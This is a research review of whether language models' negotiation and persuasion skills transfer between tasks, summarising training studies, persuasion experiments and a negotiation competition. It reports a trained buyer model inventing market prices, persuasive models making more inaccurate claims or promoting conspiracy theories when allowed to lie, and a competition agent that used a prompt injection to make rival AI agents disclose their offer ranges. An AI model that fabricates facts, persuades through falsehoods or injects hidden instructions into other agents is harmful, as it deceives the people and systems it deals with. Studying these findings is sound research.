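Imitating example bargains produced about 85% of the gain that carried over to Marketplace (0.270 of 0.317). Reinforcement learning then added 0.186 on Craigslist but only 0.047 on Marketplace, and the other four scores fell, so most of what the model learned from rewards was specific to Craigslist.

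The buyer also learned to bluff. After imitation, about 30% of its Craigslist messages mentioned market prices or comparable goods, up from about 4%. The game provides no such information, so the model made up some of these comparisons. Hua and colleagues treat this as a flaw. They don't report whether the copy trained on Craigslist also invented prices in Marketplace, so it's unclear whether deception carried over along with the low offers.

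### Training on one task after another

Hua and colleagues also trained a single model on all six tasks in turn, using the table of transfers to choose the order. They put Calendar first, so that later stages could repair any damage, and Craigslist just before Marketplace. They put Job Interview last because training on other tasks tended to lower its score. This model averaged 0.627 across the six tasks, slightly above the 0.619 that the six specialised copies averaged on their own tasks. Training in a random order gave an average of 0.584, and reversing the chosen order gave 0.562.

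The gap between the best and worst orders is much larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. But the researchers trained with each order only once, so luck in training could explain part of the gap. The best order also differed by task. The random order produced the highest Craigslist score, 0.637, while the chosen order produced the highest Calendar score, 0.742.

That Calendar score is well above the 0.540 of the copy trained only on Calendar, but the two models had different starting points. The model trained in sequence had first imitated Craigslist bargains, which had already raised its Calendar score to 0.375. Its score reached 0.621 right after Calendar training, then rose to 0.733 after CaSiNo training and 0.758 after Deal or No Deal training, without any more practice on Calendar. These later gains are better evidence of transfer because they occurred within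 a single model. The figures may be somewhat too high because they come from a small set of test scenarios that the researchers also used to choose which version of the model to keep after each stage.

The sequence also shows that a task's effect on others depends on what the model has already learned. When the untrained model practised on Calendar, its Craigslist score fell to 0.167. When a model that had already imitated Craigslist bargains practised on Calendar, its Craigslist score was 0.614. These scores come from different sets of scenarios, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Calendar practice seems to harm bargaining only in a model that hasn't yet learned to haggle.

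In another experiment, the researchers used the specialised copies as teachers for a single model. The model wrote its own replies and was trained to choose words more as the relevant teacher would have. After 60 updates it averaged 0.597 on the six tasks, and it slightly outscored its teachers on Calendar and Deal or No Deal. One small model can therefore have most of these skills. The losses in the table came from training on one task alone, so they don't prove that the tasks require incompatible skills.

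### Learning to predict the other side

Working out what the other side wants and what it will do next, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, is useful in every negotiation. Hua and colleagues tested whether they could teach this skill directly on the two division games, Craigslist and Job Interview. They asked the model to guess the other side's preferences, choose its own action, and predict the response.

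Asking the untrained model to follow these steps lowered its average score on the four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353 and cut its Job Interview score by more than half. The model identified the other side's preferences 62% of the time but predicted the next action only about 54% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model to imitate negotiations by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that included the guesses and predictions. For comparison, they trained another copy on ordinary negotiations that included only the actions. They used no reinforcement learning in either case.

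| Task | Untrained | Imitating actions only | Imitating actions, guesses and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.522 |

The extra steps helped on all four tasks, but more than half of the total benefit came from the Craigslist task. A haggler can easily tell that a seller wants a higher price, but it is harder to judge how the seller will react to a low offer, so predicting the next action may be the more useful step.

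Consistent with this, the trained models that predicted the next action more accurately also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little relationship with results. But accuracy about preferences barely changed in training, reaching between 63% and 71%, whereas accuracy about actions rose by about 30 percentage points. Because accuracy about preferences varied so little, it can't explain much of the difference in results between models, even if it matters a great deal.

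Hua and colleagues conclude that the method also improves generalization across tasks. Their evidence is that a single model trained on all four tasks together averaged 0.525 with the extra steps and 0.495 without them. But the model had been trained on every task it was tested on. To test for transfer, the researchers would have had to leave one task out of training and then test the model on it.

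### From games to mathematics

If bargaining practice develops a general ability to reason about other players, it might help with tasks that involve no bargaining. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not yet taught to follow instructions, on three games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each resource is worth a different amount to each player, so a trade can benefit both, but the reward depended only on who won. The model played both sides of every game, so its opponent improved as it did.

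The researchers then tested the model on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Its average score rose from 34.0% to 40.0% after training on negotiation alone, to 41.3% after tic-tac-toe and to 43.4% after poker. Training on all three raised it to 44.5%. Negotiation helped with mathematics, but less than tic-tac-toe or poker, which involve no persuasion or trade.

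Several checks support the overall result. Repeating the three-game training with three different random seeds gave the same average to within about half a point. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model reached 39.7%. Copies that practised poker against a fixed opponent did no better than the untrained model, and one did worse. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a version of the model that already followed instructions, its average rose only from 74.1% to 75.9%. That version had less room to improve, but its smaller gain also suggests that part of the original gain was in basic competence.

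Results on other games support the same conclusion. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. In Pig Dice, players decide when to stop rolling. The models were not trained on either game.

| Model | Simple Negotiation | Truth and Deception | Pig Dice |
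|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.6% | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 30.5% | 79.9% | 97.6% |
| Trained on poker | 28.7% | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| Trained on negotiation | 39.1% | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| Trained on all three | 33.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Instruction-following model, no game training | 46.2% | 75.5% | 97.6% |

The game Truth and Deception is the closest test here of whether negotiation practice improves persuasion. Training on negotiation raised the win rate by 33 percentage points over the untrained model's, but training on tic-tac-toe raised it by 30, so at most about 3 points of the gain can come from anything specific to negotiation. When the trained models played each other at Truth and Deception, the one trained on negotiation won 55.8% of its games and the one trained on tic-tac-toe won 48.7%, so negotiation training may have a small extra benefit. These win rates don't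 separate skill at misleading from skill at spotting a lie.

Training on tic-tac-toe also nearly doubled the win rate in Simple Negotiation. With every form of training, models went from winning almost no games of Pig Dice to losing almost none. These models had probably learned to read the rules and give a legal answer. The instruction-following model, which had not practiced any of the games, still beat the negotiation-trained model at negotiation.

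Reinforcement learning carried over well to a larger version of the same game. When Liu, Yu and colleagues increased the number of resources from five to eight, the model trained by reinforcement learning on all three games won 31.0% of its negotiations, compared with 33.2% in the original version. The win rate of the model that had imitated expert games fell from 26.7% to 8.7%. On Craigslist, by contrast, imitation carried over better than reinforcement learning. The examples the models imitated may explain the difference, since opening low works at any price, but a move copied from a game with five resources may not suit one with eight.

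### Games without any bargaining

Training on games without negotiation can produce some gains that look like negotiating skill. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, the same three-card poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to help each other play the right ones. The trained model did better at a more complex game of each kind. It improved most, by 28.7 percentage points, in a poker game with two rounds of betting.

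The researchers also had copies of the model solve problems together. When the copies argued for different answers before a judge, average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 72.5% to 76.0%. When they cooperated on an answer, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 82.2%. A larger model with 8 billion parameters improved by similar amounts. Debating resembles persuasion, but the researchers scored correct answers rather than changes of mind. The averages also include some very short tests, such as a 30-question mathematics contest in which the debating model's gain of almost 7 percentage points amounts to two more correct answers.

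Yuan and colleagues tested whether the choice of training games mattered. When they left out Hanabi, training helped almost as much in the debates (75.2%) but less when the models cooperated (80.3%). Practising cooperation seems to help specifically with cooperation, much as practising one price game helps with another. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on poker against a fixed expert opponent. This copy lost every game of tic-tac-toe and scored zero in Hanabi, while a copy that practised poker against itself improved at both.

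Not all of this transfer reflects strategy. The untrained model averaged 1.20 out of 4 points in the small version of Hanabi. Training on Hanabi raised this to 2.22, and training on tic-tac-toe raised it to 2.02, about four-fifths of the gain. Tic-tac-toe has no partner, hints or hidden cards, but in both games a badly formatted answer loses immediately and the model must decide before it runs out of space. A model could learn to format its answers and decide in time from almost any game.

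### From selling insurance to negotiating travel

Only one of these studies, *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), started from persuasion. The researchers built a system that tries to persuade customers to buy motor insurance and trained it on 1,545 conversations, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4o had drafted and people had checked. Four small models analyse each conversation. One suggests a persuasive strategy, and the others identify what the customer wants, how the customer feels and which insurance terms matter. A fifth model, the selector, decides which of these analyses to use, and a sixth writes the reply. The researchers trained the selector by reinforcement learning and the writer by imitation.

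They then tested the system on DEAL, a collection of negotiations about travel. A language model rated the replies.

| Writer | Test | No extra training | Imitation only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Insurance | 2.86 | 3.48 | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Travel | 2.41 | 2.64 | 2.79 |
| Phi-3 mini | Insurance | 2.79 | 3.39 | 3.86 |
| Phi-3 mini | Travel | 2.37 | 2.56 | 2.72 |

The gain on travel was about a third of the gain on insurance. The travel test didn't involve any negotiating, so this gain doesn't show transfer from persuasion to negotiation. The system wrote single replies to existing conversations, so its words never affected what the other side did next, and it never reached a deal. The judge rated how persuasive the replies seemed, and a model can raise that rating by sounding warmer. Human raters preferred the full system's insurance replies but didn't rate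 the travel replies.

Results were mixed on other measures, which compared the replies with those in the original negotiations. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the full system with Llama scored 0.536 on travel, below the 0.552 of the version trained only by imitation. It is unclear from the main text whether Kirti and colleagues retrained any part of the system on travel conversations. If they did, part of the gain would come from direct training on travel.

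No study reviewed here trained a model to persuade and then tested how well it bargained with people, or the reverse. Truth and Deception and the travel conversations come closest, but both used a language model in place of the person.

### A strategic skill or a set of habits?

These results have two possible explanations. Training might develop a strategic skill, such as working out what the other side will accept and conceding only what is worth little to the model. Or it might teach simpler habits that happen to help in several tasks, such as opening low, formatting answers correctly or thinking for longer before replying.

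The leap in Pig Dice suggests that better formatting explains much of the change in the model that started without instruction training. It doesn't explain the results of Hua and colleagues, whose model already followed instructions. If practice with the format had driven their results, training on any task should have raised scores on all of them, but training on price lowered scores on most of the other tasks.

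Longer reasoning is also an unlikely explanation. In the four tasks where Hua and colleagues measured it, the trained models wrote less per turn in total than the untrained one, although their messages to the other side were longer. Yuan and colleagues penalised long answers, and when they removed the penalty from a model trained on tic-tac-toe, its answers became longer and its Hanabi score fell. Some reasoning still seems necessary. In one version of the training by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

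Low opening offers probably explain most of the transfer between the price games, since imitating Craigslist bargains was enough to produce that transfer. One could test this by prompting the untrained model to open at a third of its limit and keep the limit secret. If it then did nearly as well on Marketplace as the trained model, the training would have taught little more than those two rules.

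The best evidence for a more general skill comes from Calendar. Training on dividing objects or agreeing on a contract raised the Calendar score by between 0.030 and 0.072, although scheduling a meeting involves no price and no objects to divide. Refusing more often does not seem to explain the gain, because the models trained on price also learned to hold out, and their Calendar scores fell slightly. The division and contract games, like Calendar, require the model to compare several possible agreements and work out which is best for its own side, a narrower skill than negotiation in general.

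This evidence comes mostly from small models in one family. Hua and colleagues used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and the other two game studies mainly used close relatives of it. A small model that reveals its budget in its first message can improve a lot by training on any price game. More capable models may already have these skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 out of 1 on Marketplace without any training by Hua and colleagues, so training on Craigslist could raise that score by at most 0.015.

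## Do bargaining and persuasion draw on the same abilities?

Bargaining and persuasion probably share some basic abilities in language models, such as writing fluently and following a conversation, but success at each seems to depend mainly on different things. Models change people's opinions mostly by supplying many factual claims in a short time. A bargainer gains more from making a good opening offer, keeping its limits secret and getting something back for each concession. Direct tests of transfer between the two are rare, so the causes of success at each are the best available clue to whether skill at one would carry over to the other.

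### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information the models had about each participant. The table shows how many points each change shifted opinions on the 100-point agreement scale.

| Change | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | +1.6 |
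| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be zero) |
| Using information about the participant | +0.4 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. This raised the effect of an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no measurable difference. In haggling, by contrast, imitation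 gave small models large gains, perhaps because a low opening offer is easier to copy than a sense of which argument will work.

Larger models were more persuasive when they all had the same post-training. Among commercial models, which developers train in different ways, the link between size and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger.

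The researchers also gave the models eight different sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than that simple instruction, namely moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judging).

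Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but didn't directly control the number of claims, and instructions to use evidence may also have changed the tone of the conversation or the choice of argument.

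Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share fell when models focused most on being informative. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% with instructions to use facts and 78% with other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

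Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large open model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. They were much less effective at promoting the theories when told to use only accurate information. One explanation is that few facts support a false theory.

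### Models against skilled persuaders

If models persuade by supplying information, they should have an advantage over people, who type more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten British policy proposals. Participants exchanged messages with a partner for two to ten turns, usually about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

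The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. Most groups also had time to prepare. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed at the same task over three weeks.

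| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Attitude change | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

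The last row compares the debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment, which did slightly better than the AI average across all three experiments. In the first two experiments, even the most persuasive person moved attitudes by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 fewer than the AI models' average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

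For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with an AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on attitudes rose by one point, which was within the margin of error.

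The gap closed when the researchers held some of the AI models to about the coached debaters' length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and 95 seconds per reply, while the AI normally wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The estimated difference between the limited models and the debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The limited models also made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well the partner understood them.

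Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Whether participants felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported increase implies that coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded no better, so the debaters got more out of each claim. They may have chosen better claims or had some other skill that counting claims doesn't capture. The slowed AI must also have had other strengths, since it matched elite debaters without its usual speed.

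In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

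The experiments come closest to bargaining here, because the persuader wants something that costs the other person money. Participants rated Claude well above the canvassers for helping them plan how to act and for building up their commitment step by step, both of which could also help a negotiator close a deal. But they rated Claude higher on all seven methods they were asked about, so the ratings may only reflect that Claude had convinced them. Claude also had nothing to trade, no limit to hide and no bad offer to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

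Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI models' effect on these participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

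### Knowing what the other side wants

Unlike a persuader, who can keep making claims without giving anything up, a bargainer who concedes freely ends up with a bad deal. Knowing what the other side values helps a bargainer choose what to concede. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested whether models can benefit from this knowledge. They had copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty.

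Each side had private weights for the terms, which determined how much a contract was worth to it. If U is the value of the agreed contract, d the value of walking away and M the value of the side's ideal contract, its score is

(U − d) / (M − d).

For example, if a contract is worth 0.3 to the buyer, walking away −0.1 and the ideal contract 0.7, the buyer scores (0.3 + 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.5. In some bargains, the researchers gave one or both sides a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. They ran 100 bargains for each arrangement.

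| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect, since a seller that knows what the buyer cares about should be able to charge for it. More of these bargains also failed. If the scores cover only completed deals, as they do in the study's second experiment, and each failed bargain counts as zero, then the seller's score per attempt drops from about 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's hardly changes.

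The models knew something about the other side's priorities, so ignorance wasn't the problem. They wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and another model compared it with the other side's true priorities. The researchers gave some buyers a list of the seller's priorities, and by the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of what those buyers had written about those priorities was correct. Having the list makes that result less impressive, but models without one also did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

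Cosentino and colleagues then checked what the models did with this knowledge. They measured each revised offer in two ways:

- **Concession:** c = Σ max(0, d × Δ), summed over the terms the model mentioned when reasoning about the other side. Here d is +1 if the model thinks the other side wants more of a term and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less, and Δ is the change in the offer.
- **Own gain:** g = (1/K) Σ s × Δ, averaged over the model's own K most important terms. Here s is +1 if the model wants more of a term and −1 if it wants less.

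Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants faster delivery and cuts the delivery time by 0.3 of its range, which is a concession of 0.3. In the same offer, the seller raises the price by 0.2. If price is one of the seller's two most important terms and the other stays the same, the seller's own gain is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. A skilled bargainer would pair concessions with gains like this, but when the models conceded, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. It was lowest for the side that had the list, whether buyer or seller.

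When buyers and sellers wanted different versions of a feature, such as the car's model or interior, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior didn't get a meaningfully higher price in return. The final price correlated much more strongly with the first price either side proposed than with how much the two sides cared about price. This fits the five-model tournament, where the most successful seller opened with the highest price.

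In a second experiment, the researchers made both sides name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without making the other worse off.

The lists did make deals more efficient. When both sides had one, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053. So the models could use knowledge of the other side to create value, but they didn't claim a larger share for themselves. That looks more like the agreeableness that Bergemann and colleagues suspected in general-purpose models than an inability to plan. A seller that learns what the buyer wants may simply try to provide it. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from 2025, and newer ones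 may bargain better.

People seem to adjust to their circumstances more than language models do. *LLM Rationalis?* compares human negotiators with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side has more power. The people adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models made offers at the extremes of the range where agreement was possible, regardless of their leverage.

### Warm and ruthless bargainers

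Bargaining also requires keeping the other side willing to negotiate. In 2025, MIT researchers held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents negotiated more than 180,000 times, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions.

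Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a competition whose entrants practised with the sale of a used lamp, then tried their agents in a negotiation they hadn't seen. In the final round, 197 agents each faced all the others in three negotiations, over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The organizers scored the value each agent claimed, the value both sides created together, the impression the agent made and the number of messages it needed.

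The organizers also had a language model rate every set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing the agent's own interests). An agent could score high on both. Warm agents reached more deals and generally did better. Dominant agents could get good terms when they reached a deal, but Walsh reports that aggressive ones were more likely to finish without a deal.

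An agent called "The Art of the Deal", told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, drove away so many other agents that it had trouble claiming value. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote out its reasoning before bargaining. Its instructions were to consider its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away. Negotiation textbooks would recommend this preparation, but few people would do it before each of hundreds of negotiations.

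Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that works on AI but that a person would probably recognize. It sent its counterparts what looked like a technical instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one, and told them it wouldn't see the answers. Many evidently complied, since the agent was among the best at claiming value. But it ranked in the bottom eighth for the impression it left.

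The link between warmth and success is a correlation. Entrants chose their own instructions, and those who included warmth may have written better instructions in other ways too. The scoring also rewarded agents for making a good impression, which favours warm agents, but warm agents also reached more deals. Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't walk away.

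### Where the two activities overlap

The table compares the main findings. The persuasion entries on secrecy and refusal are inferences from the nature of the task, since none of these studies tested either one in persuasion.

| | Changing opinions | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Making many factual claims | Strongest known predictor of success | No evidence of a comparable benefit |
| Knowing about the other party | Adds less than half a point | Makes deals more efficient, with no clear gain for the side that knows |
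| Warmth | Deep canvassing does worse than a basic instruction | Goes with more deals |
| Opening position | Not tested | Final price follows the first price |
| Secrecy | Rarely needed | Protects the bargainer's limit |
| Refusal | Nothing to refuse | Prevents bad deals |

Facts can help a bargainer, such as when a buyer points out that similar bicycles sell for less. But a fact changes the price only if it changes what the other side will accept. Talking more also carries a risk for a bargainer that a persuader doesn't face. A buyer who explains in detail why the bicycle is perfect for the daily commute gives the seller a reason to hold out for a higher price.

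Knowing about the other party helped models surprisingly little in both bargaining and persuasion. In persuasion, this may be because a good argument works on most people, so tailoring it adds little. In bargaining, the two sides' priorities differed at random, so models could have gained a lot from knowing what the other side wanted, but they didn't.

### The case for a common core

Bargaining and persuasion both require a model to write clearly, remember what the other party has said and plan several messages ahead, so improvements in these abilities should help with both. This would explain why larger models are more persuasive when their later training is the same, and why the larger sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained scored higher than the smaller ones.

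The best evidence that bargaining and persuasion draw on the same abilities comes from agents that learn about the other party and then act on what they learn. The most successful persuader trained by Liu, Shen and colleagues usually began by asking what worried the other side, much as "Therapist 2.0" did in the MIT competition. Hua and colleagues found that models bargained better after training that included predicting the other side's next move. A model that learned to ask questions, use the answers and make predictions while persuading might well do the same while bargaining.

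Some writers define persuasion so broadly that negotiation is partly persuasion by definition. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls persuasion "a loose family of abilities" that includes deception and building relationships, and lists diplomats' negotiations as an example of persuasion at a professional level. But these abilities may still differ, and grouping them under one name doesn't mean that practice at one improves another.

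The ability that bargaining and persuasion share may also be simpler than planning. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan found that models could sway both their opponents and the audience in informal debates. They tested the models' understanding of the debates separately, because convincing dialogue doesn't prove that a model understands the argument. If fluency is enough to persuade people, a persuasive model may have little of the planning ability that bargaining requires.

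The car sales are the hardest result to explain if bargaining and persuasion share a common core of ability. Those models wrote fluently, described the other side's priorities accurately and could state a sensible trade, yet they didn't get better terms for themselves as a result. A common core also doesn't explain why GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, a larger model from the same company. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o's later training affected persuasion more than a large difference in general ability did.

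### The case for separate skills

Much of models' persuasiveness comes from the amount they can write. Limiting the AI models in the 2026 experiments to human speed and length reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about a third. A bargaining model can't make up for a bad offer with a longer message. It has to choose when to stay silent about its limit, hold firm or leave, and persuasion gives no practice in any of these.

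Training for persuasion could even make a model worse at bargaining. A persuader succeeds when the other person agrees, so it learns to seek agreement, but a bargainer that always seeks agreement accepts bad deals. The sellers trained by Bergemann and colleagues did this when walking away earned them nothing. Training for bargaining might also make a model less persuasive, if learning to conceal information and refuse offers made it less open and informative.

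This account doesn't easily explain the AI models' performance at human speed. Without their main advantage, they still matched debaters with an average of almost nine years' competitive experience. They may have been good at choosing arguments or responding to objections, which would also be useful in a negotiation. The success of warm agents is also hard to reconcile with this account, because building rapport is a social skill that seems likely to help in both bargaining and persuasion.

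The two accounts predict different results for an experiment that would be easy to run. Researchers could limit a bargaining model to about 50 words every 90 seconds, as in the persuasion experiments, and have it negotiate with people. If its results hardly changed, its bargaining wouldn't depend on the speed and volume that help it persuade. In a second test, researchers could use the software that picks the most persuasive of 12 replies to choose a bargaining model's messages without changing its offers. If the model then got better prices, persuasive skill would have carried over to bargaining.

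## Do models that score well on one test score well on others?

A good score on one test of bargaining or persuasion is only weak evidence that a model will do well on another. When researchers gave fifteen models nine persuasion tests, seven models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation between the reliable tests was 0.25. Some of that agreement came from general capability, because larger and newer models tend to do better at most things. These comparisons involve no training, so they can't show whether training on one task improves performance on another.

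### A rank correlation with five models

The table shows how five invented models rank on tests of general knowledge, haggling and persuasion, with 1 for the best.

| Model | General knowledge | Haggling | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hazel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Larch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maple | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Oak | 5 | 5 | 4 |

To compare haggling with persuasion, take the difference d between each model's two ranks. The differences are 1, −1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

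ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

Models that haggle well also tend to persuade well, but haggling and persuasion scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general knowledge. Models that know more may also be larger and newer, follow instructions better and lose track of conversations less often, all of which help on almost any test. The link between haggling and persuasion may therefore reflect these general advantages rather than a shared skill.

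A partial correlation removes the part of the agreement that a third measure can predict. If x is haggling, y is persuasion and c is general knowledge, it is

(ρxy − ρxc ρyc) / √((1 − ρxc²)(1 − ρyc²)) = (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ −0.05.

So if two of these models were equally knowledgeable, knowing which was the better haggler would be almost no help in predicting which was the better persuader.

Controlling for general capability can remove part of the skill being measured. If a model persuades people because it knows many facts, its knowledge is part of its persuasive skill. A partial correlation near zero means that two tests share little beyond general capability, but capable models may still do well on both.

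Small samples are another problem. With five models, only a perfect rank correlation is significant at the 5% level. With ten models, the correlation must reach about 0.65, and with fifteen, about 0.52. Even these thresholds are too low when several models come from the same developer, because those models share training data and behave similarly.

### Eighteen games and ten models

SocialGym (He et al.) ran 4,588 plays of its 22 games with ten models, ranging from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It ranked the models on the 18 competitive games, in which every model played every role against the others and the rules of each game decided who won. The rankings use Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

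The games fall into five families. In hidden-role games such as Werewolves, players talk to work out who secretly belongs to the other team. Social strategy games depend on alliances and votes, and bluffing games depend on hidden cards, dice or goods. The two competitive economic games are Bargaining, in which two players split tokens, and Bohnanza, in which four players trade cards. In normal-form games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, players make a simple choice each round without talking.

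The table gives the rank correlation of each family with the overall ranking, with the hidden-role games, and with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Some figures are calculated from the study's published ratings and benchmark scores.

| Family | Games | Overall ranking | Hidden-role games | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.96 | | 0.81 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
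| Normal-form | 4 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

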